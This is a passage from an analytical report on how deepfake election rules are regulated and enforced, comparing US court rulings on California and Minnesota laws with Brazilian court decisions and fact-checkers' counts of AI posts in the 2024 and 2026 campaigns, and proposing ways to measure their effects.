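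California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other content, and allowed lawsuits against platforms that didn't comply. X, which had joined the challenge, argued that deciding what to carry is a publisher's job, so punishing a platform for deciding wrongly treats it as the publisher, which federal law prohibits. Judge Mendez agreed in August 2025. Because this was enough to strike down AB 2655, he didn't need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

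An American state therefore can't simply copy Brazil's joint liability for platforms. It can still regulate the campaign that makes an advertisement, because Section 230 does not shield people from liability for their own material. Congress could amend Section 230, but a new federal duty on platforms would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

Immunity helps satire because it removes the incentive companies have in Brazil, under joint liability, to delete doubtful posts. But a candidate who finds a convincing forgery has to persuade the company to act or find the person who posted it, and finding that person is almost useless in the last hours before a vote.

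### Minnesota's narrower definition

Minnesota's law covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe them. But a first offence can bring up to 90 days in jail, and a convicted candidate can lose a nomination or office.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged the law in September 2024. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it while the case continued. She found that Kohls did not face a real risk of prosecution because his videos were labelled parodies that a reasonable person would not believe. Franson had waited about 16 months to sue, which undercut her claim of urgency. A federal appeals court upheld the decision later that year.

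In the same case, one of the state's misinformation experts had used a chatbot to help prepare a statement that cited nonexistent articles, and Provinzino excluded the statement.

Neither court decided that the law was constitutional. The requirement that a deepfake look realistic helped Minnesota by preventing a parodist from challenging the law, but it would not block a challenge from someone whose video looked authentic. X challenged the law more directly in April 2025, on both free speech and Section 230 grounds. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on either argument.

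### Would a disclosure rule survive?

A labeling requirement is easier to defend than a ban because the speaker can still publish the message. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court let companies spend freely on election advertising but upheld a requirement that such advertisements disclose who was responsible for them. Mendez's October 2024 order against AB 2839 also left in place a duty to disclose manipulation in audio-only material.

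A rule with a good chance of surviving a court challenge would apply to paid campaign advertisements but not to jokes on social media, require a notice that is readable without covering the picture, and place the duty on the advertiser rather than the platform. California's AB 2355 is close to this. It requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, and the lawsuits against the other two laws did not target it.

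But the First Amendment also limits rules that force people to speak, and a duty to label every use of AI could cover trivial edits. Limiting the duty to realistic scenes that never happened, as Israel's rules roughly do, would reduce that problem. An American court would be more likely to strike down India's requirement that a label cover 10% of the display, although that label would leave far more of the picture visible than California's font rule did.

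In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an advertisement with a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying "Every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but there was no footage of him saying them. A small label disclosed the use of AI. A clearer label would have corrected the impression that viewers were watching a recording, but it would not have given them the context of the quotation.

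By late October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified more than 200 advertisements with AI content in the midterm campaign, most of them tied to Republicans. Its co-director Erika Franklin Fowler said the group had found less than $50,000 of spending on such advertisements in the 2024 election cycle, according to Bot Mutiny. These figures don't give a growth rate, because the first counts advertisements and the second counts spending. Fowler added that much of the AI use carried no disclaimer. Some of those advertisements may not have legally needed one, because AI disclosure requirements for American campaigns still depend largely on the state.

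## What the enforcement figures show

Researchers in Brazil have counted court decisions on deepfakes, and fact-checkers have counted AI posts about the election. Both numbers rose steeply before the October 2026 vote. But the two counts don't cover the same posts, so their ratio isn't the share of illegal material that the courts dealt with.

### Judgments from the 2024 elections

For *Construindo Consensos*, a technical note from the institute IDP, Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) searched the TSE's website and the legal database Jusbrasil for decisions containing "deepfake" or "deep fake". They kept only decisions made after the 2024 AI rules took effect and stopped on 19 September 2024, 17 days before the first round of the municipal elections. Their search therefore missed the end of the campaign and the appeals that followed, including those over the fake celebrity endorsements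 in Fortaleza.

The note is mainly about how the regional courts reasoned. In the first months of the ban, judges already disagreed on several points, including whether a message must be political before an electoral court can act on it, whether a deepfake in a private group has to go viral, and whether it must be capable of causing harm.

Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, also studied regional cases from 2024, but did not try to measure how common they were. They concluded that the rules gave judges an important legal basis for stopping manipulated content that was untrue, out of context or offensive to candidates. That seems right, but a study of cases in which judges applied a rule can't show how many deepfakes never reached a judge.

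The most systematic of the 2024 studies is a master's dissertation from the University of Brasília. Azevedo (2025), in *Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições*, analysed 101 regional judgments and recorded the same details for each in a spreadsheet:

- the court and the content of the deepfake;
- the court's reasons for finding, or not finding, a deepfake;
- the parties and gender of the people on each side;
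- the race of the person targeted.

Courts cited manipulation, falsity and potential harm when they found a deepfake. When they didn't, they cited the post's purpose, its potential for harm and where it appeared. The deepfake ban mentions neither falsity nor harm, so many regional judges were evidently adding conditions to it. This partly supports Evandro Leitão's lawyers, who told the TSE in the Fortaleza case that regional courts did not apply the ban literally.

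White men were the main targets, which is less surprising given that they also made up a large share of the candidates, particularly for mayor. Comparing the risk fairly would require the number of deepfakes per candidate in each group. For example, if women made up 15% of candidates and 20% of targets, four in five targets would be men, but a woman's risk would still be about 1.4 times a man's.

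The main argument about women in Azevedo's dissertation is that deepfakes against women candidates are gender-based political violence, because they attack a candidate's honour to suggest that women don't belong in politics. Azevedo also argues that this violence weighs more heavily on Black women. Neither argument depends on women being the most frequent targets.

Azevedo also looked at news reports of deepfakes against women, which can include cases that a search of electoral judgments would miss. A candidate who finds a fake nude of herself may go to the police instead, or decide that a court case would only bring it more attention.

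The set of 101 judgments is probably incomplete. The dissertation's list of abbreviations includes 14 of Brazil's 27 regional courts, but not Maranhão's. If those are the courts where Azevedo found judgments, the sample omits the Icatu case, in which the Maranhão court declined to punish a parody of *Jornal Nacional*.

Even a complete set of regional judgments would leave out most disputes from 2024, because it would not include cases in which a candidate paid a local judge's small fine without appealing.

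### The 356% rise

The best-known figure for 2026 comes from IDP's Elections and Technology Observatory, working with Jusbrasil. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports that they identified 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020. It is unclear which earlier period the 356% increase is measured against, but the total of 403 narrows the possibilities.

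A rise of 356% means 4.56 times as many decisions. If the base period had *b* decisions, 2026 had 4.56*b*, and together they can't exceed 403:

*b* + 4.56*b* ≤ 403, so *b* ≤ 72

The base period therefore had at most 72 decisions, and 2026 had at most about 330 when the count ended.

The comparison is therefore unlikely to be with the whole of 2024, since Azevedo found 101 regional judgments on that year's elections alone. A comparison with the same months of 2024 would fit better, because many judgments on the 2024 elections came late that year or afterwards. The two searches may also have used different terms or counted different kinds of decision.

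Part of the rise may come from the type of election. Disputes over national and state offices, unlike those over mayors, start in the regional courts or the TSE. If higher courts' rulings are easier to find in a database, the count would rise even if the number of disputes stayed the same.

It is also unclear how many of the 403 decisions went against the person who posted the content. A decision can be an urgent order, a refusal to issue one, a final judgment or a ruling on appeal. Leitão's TikTok video alone led to four rulings, which should not be counted as four deepfakes or four successful complaints.

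Macedo (2025) studied Brazilian deepfake litigation from 2018 to 2024, a period that began six years before the ban. The early decisions in a count that starts in 2020 must also rest on older law, such as the rules on false statements, so they are not enforcement of the AI rules.

### A wider rise in online disputes

Complaints about online campaigning in general grew in 2026. The electoral courts received 9,571 cases on disinformation and irregular digital advertising up to 1 October, compared with about 3,400 in the same period of 2022 (Spagnuolo, 2026, *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*). These cases rose from 4.1% to 11.4% of the courts' total.

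A larger share of Brazil's election cases were about the internet in 2026 than in 2022, but the percentages imply that the total number of cases hardly changed. Dividing 9,571 by 11.4% gives about 84,000 cases in 2026, and dividing 3,400 by 4.1% gives about 83,000 in 2022.

Most of these cases concern irregular advertising on social networks and elsewhere online, including paid promotion. A complaint that a candidate paid to promote a genuine video would count the same as one about a cloned voice, so the figure doesn't measure AI disputes. But it suggests that decisions on deepfakes would probably have risen somewhat even if the technology had not changed.

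The smallest count is the most closely tied to the deepfake ban. Jornal de Brasília found more than 50 cases that the TSE's ruling of 1 September could affect. These were pending disputes, though, and some concerned videos from before the campaign.

Spagnuolo's count and the tally of TSE cases both stop before the first round. It is unclear how many deepfake decisions the courts had issued by the run-off on 25 October, or how many of the pending cases ended in a fine.

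### How common the material was

According to a guide for journalists by ITS Rio, the predicted mass use of deepfakes did not happen in the 2024 elections, and fact-checkers and authorities could still verify those that circulated. Most disinformation was of an older kind, such as real footage cut to change its meaning.

The fact-checking agency Lupa found that false content made with AI increased by 308% from 2024 to 2025, as reported in Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). An increase of 308% means about four times as much, so the headline understates the growth. Brazil held nationwide elections in 2024 but not in 2025, so the election calendar doesn't explain the increase.

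The similarity between Lupa's 308% and the 356% rise in decisions is a coincidence, and it does not show that the courts kept pace. Lupa's figure is for 2025 and covers false content on any subject that came to a fact-checker's attention, while the rise in decisions is for 2026 and covers rulings about elections.

Lupa and FAAP, a private university in São Paulo, found at least 40 viral political videos and images made with AI between February and June 2026. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), a machine-written entry, reports that detection tools frequently failed to identify them. If so, a count that relied on software alone would be too low, and would be most likely to miss the most convincing fakes.

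For the campaign itself, Lupa ran a monitoring project called VigIA with an AI laboratory at the State University of Campinas. Three detection tools look for signs of AI in suspicious posts, and researchers then review the results. Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, gives the figures for 16 August to 28 September:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
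| Suspicious political posts collected | 1,941 |
| Analysed so far | 972 |
| Confirmed as made or altered with AI | 920 |
| Classed as deepfakes | 554 |
| Without an AI label | 549 |

About 95% of the analysed posts involved AI, but the researchers started with posts that already looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't show how common AI was in Brazilian political posts overall. The same limit applies to an early count in Correio do Brasil's *IA é usada sem identificação em contas oficiais de candidatos* (2026), in which 282 of 314 suspect items from the first 11 days of the campaign involved AI.

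On 24 October, the day before the run-off, the total was 1,423 AI posts, 54% of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The 503 extra posts could all have come from the 969 suspicious posts that the project still had to analyse at the end of September, so they don't necessarily mean that more AI material appeared in October.

The unlabelled share fell from 60% to 54%, which implies that about 44% of the added posts lacked a label. Campaigns may have become more careful, or the researchers may have dealt with the most obvious breaches first.

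Lupa and the TSE define deepfakes differently. Lupa counts videos and still images that make a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. The TSE's ban excludes still images but covers fictional people, and since September it has applied only to realistic material in campaign advertising. Some of the 554 are therefore lawful, or unlawful for another reason, and Lupa's count would not include a fake interview with an invented voter, which could be illegal.

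### Who posted it, and why

Candidates' and parties' own accounts behaved quite differently from everyone else's. Official accounts published 24.5% of the AI posts in Lupa's September data, or about 225 of the 920. Combining this with Bezerra's other figures gives the following estimates:

| | Official accounts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts | About 225 | About 695 |
| Unlabelled | 75 (33%) | 474 (68%) |
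| Deepfakes | 29 (13%) | 525 (76%) |

Official accounts labelled about two thirds of their AI posts, compared with about one third for other people. The difference is large, though the percentages are approximate because Lupa may not have defined official accounts the same way for each figure.

One would expect this if the rules influence those with the most to lose from breaking them. Candidates can lose their registration or seat, and their rivals' lawyers watch their pages. But the figures don't prove that the rules made candidates careful. Even without a ban, campaigns might keep fakes off their official pages because voters would blame them for the deception, and they can leave the riskier material to supporters.

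Only 29 of the 554 deepfakes, about 5%, came from candidates or parties. The heaviest sanctions in Brazilian law therefore apply to very few of the fakes, unless a court can link a supporter's post to a campaign. Beatriz Farrugia, who led Lupa's report, sees enforcement as a challenge because most of the deepfakes came from ordinary users, and anonymous accounts are hard to trace.

Most often, the posts promoted a candidate (414 posts, or 45%), although deepfakes are usually pictured as attacks. About a quarter were attacks, and another quarter were humour or satire. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) similarly describes fake endorsements, with millions of views, as the most frequent use of AI in the campaign.

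Fake endorsements are hard to police through complaints because often only a rival has a reason to object, and the rival has to find the video first.

The large share of humour among AI posts affects how the enforcement figures can be interpreted. If a quarter of AI posts are jokes, a court that ordered the removal of every AI post it saw would record a high total but also suppress a good deal of lawful speech. A low total can mean that judges are slow or that they are leaving satire alone.

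### When decisions triple and enforcement weakens

Suppose that in one election people post 500 illegal deepfakes, and in the next they post 3,000. The courts issue 50 decisions the first time and 150 the second. Some decisions are appeals in cases already counted, and in others the judge refuses to act. Each of the remaining decisions deals with one deepfake:

| | First election | Second election |
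|---|---|---|
| Illegal deepfakes | 500 | 3,000 |
| Decisions | 50 | 150 |
| Appeals in cases already counted | 5 | 30 |
| Refusals | 10 | 30 |
| Deepfakes acted on | 35 | 90 |
| Share acted on | 7% | 3% |

The chance that a court would act on any given deepfake would have fallen by more than half, even though a newspaper could correctly report that decisions had tripled.

These numbers are invented, and the share of posts isn't always the best measure. If the 90 deepfakes in the second election included the most popular ones, the courts might have dealt with deepfakes that drew 60% of all views, compared with 40% in the first. Judges could reasonably ignore 2,000 clumsy videos that hardly anybody watched to save time.

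A fall in decisions is just as easy to misread, because it might mean that the rules were deterring people, that complainants had given up, or that judges had started to read the ban more narrowly.

A ruling changed Brazil's definition on 1 September, during the campaign. Decisions from August and late September may therefore apply different tests to the same kind of video. In *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*, Archegas (2026) wrote at the end of September that a project monitoring the new rules had found unprecedented interpretations and difficulties in applying them. Any total for 2026 should at least separate decisions made before the ruling from those made after it.

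### The disputes that reach a judge

Courts mostly hear complaints from people who have lawyers. Maia (2026) reports in *Deepfakes impulsionam judicialização nas campanhas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* that deepfakes were driving litigation between the two main presidential campaigns by the time of the September ruling. A first-time candidate for a state assembly, by contrast, may not learn about a fake until after the vote.

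The presidential race also dominated the material that Lupa found. Lula appeared in 379 of the 920 posts and Flávio Bolsonaro in 190. The true imbalance between national and local races may be smaller, because monitors recognise a fake Lula more easily than a fake state deputy. Courts and fact-checkers could both miss local fakes for this reason, so agreement between their counts would not rule out an undercount.

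Complaint totals are a poor guide to whether the courts treat both sides equally. In the months before the campaign, one in four AI items targeted Lula, and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro was the second most frequent target, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA* (2026). Using data from a separate monitoring project, Observatório IA nas Eleições, Motta (2026) reported in *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento* that Flávio Bolsonaro and the Liberal Party led the political use of deepfakes in the same period.

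If one party publishes more deepfakes, an impartial court will probably rule against it more often. A court could also be biased even if it ruled against both parties equally often. To test for bias, a researcher would have to check whether judges ruled the same way on similar videos from each side. Lupa classed 34% of the posts showing Lula as attacks and 39% as humour, while 40% of those showing Flávio Bolsonaro aimed to help his candidacy. Because the posts differed in purpose, complaints about the two men would often raise different legal questions.

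Database searches also introduce errors. A search for "deepfake" will miss a ruling that never uses the word, as may happen when the case concerns an unlabelled AI-generated image of a landscape. It will also return a ruling that mentions deepfakes only because the losing side alleged one. An urgent order from a single judge may also be harder to find than a full judgment.

The TSE's repository doesn't solve this problem. TSE (2026) describes it as a collection of the court's own judgments, so it leaves out regional court decisions and probably the urgent orders of single justices.

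### Time online and views

Early and late removals count equally in official totals. Suppose two fakes would each get a million views if left up, and a platform removes one after 50,000 views and the other after 950,000. Each removal adds one to the total, but the first prevents 950,000 views and the second prevents 50,000.

Authorities rarely publish how quickly posts were removed or how many views they had by then, which would help show whether removal came before a post spread widely. Even the view count in the judgment on Lindbergh Farias's football video came from the Liberal Party's complaint. South Korea's figures on deletion requests and India's totals of posts "acted on" also leave out removal times and earlier views.

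A useful public record would give each post an anonymous number and list:

- when the post first appeared and when someone complained;
- when the judge ruled and when the platform complied;
- the number of views at each of those times;
- the rule that the post broke, and whether a higher court reversed the order;
- any copies that the platform found.

Platforms already have the times and view counts, and courts know when they received and ruled on each complaint. Publishing this information after the election would avoid drawing attention to a fake while it could still influence votes. It would also show how many lawful posts were removed, which is as important as the number of illegal posts removed.

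### Effects on campaigns

None of these datasets shows whether enforcement changed campaigns' behaviour, because, like the chatbot audits, they lack a control group. Comparing 2024 with 2026 wouldn't solve this, since the tools became much better and the elections were for different offices.

The TSE's September ruling allows a better test of whether campaigns respond to the law, because it exempted crude campaign videos from the deepfake ban but not realistic ones. If campaigns do respond, crude videos should have become more common relative to realistic ones.

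For example, suppose that official accounts posted ten crude and ten realistic clips per day before the ruling, and 25 crude and 15 realistic ones per day afterwards. The realistic clips increased by half as the vote approached. If the crude ones had followed the same trend, they would have risen to 15 per day. The additional ten crude clips per day would be an estimate of the ruling's effect.

Lupa's posts could support such a study if people who didn't know the dates judged how realistic each one was. The result would still be uncertain, because Justice Mendonça had proposed the realism test a week before the ruling and some campaigns may have acted on it early. Better tools could also have reduced the number of crude clips, which would hide part of the effect.

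A researcher could use the blackout before the vote to make a similar comparison, between AI pictures of candidates and AI landscapes. If the number of candidate pictures fell sharply on the Thursday evening and the number of landscapes did not, the blackout would be the most likely reason. The researcher would have to count unlabelled pictures too, because otherwise a campaign that only dropped its labels would appear to have complied.

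Researchers could measure deterrence after a complaint by comparing accounts that come before strict judges with accounts that come before lenient ones. Where a court assigns similar complaints at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. If the accounts that came before strict judges later post fewer illegal fakes, the strict orders probably had an effect.

### Effects on voters

It is unclear whether any study has measured how Brazil's enforcement affected voters in 2026. The counts can't show this because they don't record who saw a fake, whether those people believed it or how they voted. If a fake endorsement gets millions of views, many may come from people who already supported the candidate and enjoyed it as a joke.

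Researchers could estimate the immediate effect on voting intentions by showing one group a labelled fake, another the same fake without a label and a third an unrelated video, then asking everyone how they plan to vote. But with support near 50%, they would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point. A smaller study that found no effect could have missed one large enough to decide a close race.

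Such an experiment would also measure the effect of watching a fake, not the effect of a court order. People may see a video several times, hear about it from friends or read a correction the next day. Removing the video might reduce all of this, or it might draw news coverage to a video few people had seen.

Platforms could help measure the effect of the order itself. Suppose Instagram removed a fake at 15:00 and its records showed which users would have received it that afternoon. Researchers could survey those who opened the app shortly before 15:00 and similar users who opened it shortly afterwards. If Instagram also removed copies, the two groups would differ mainly in whether they saw the fake. One video would probably reach too few people in that short period for a reliable answer, so researchers would have to combine many removals. They would need the exact time of each removal and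 the platforms' cooperation, under rules that protected users' privacy.
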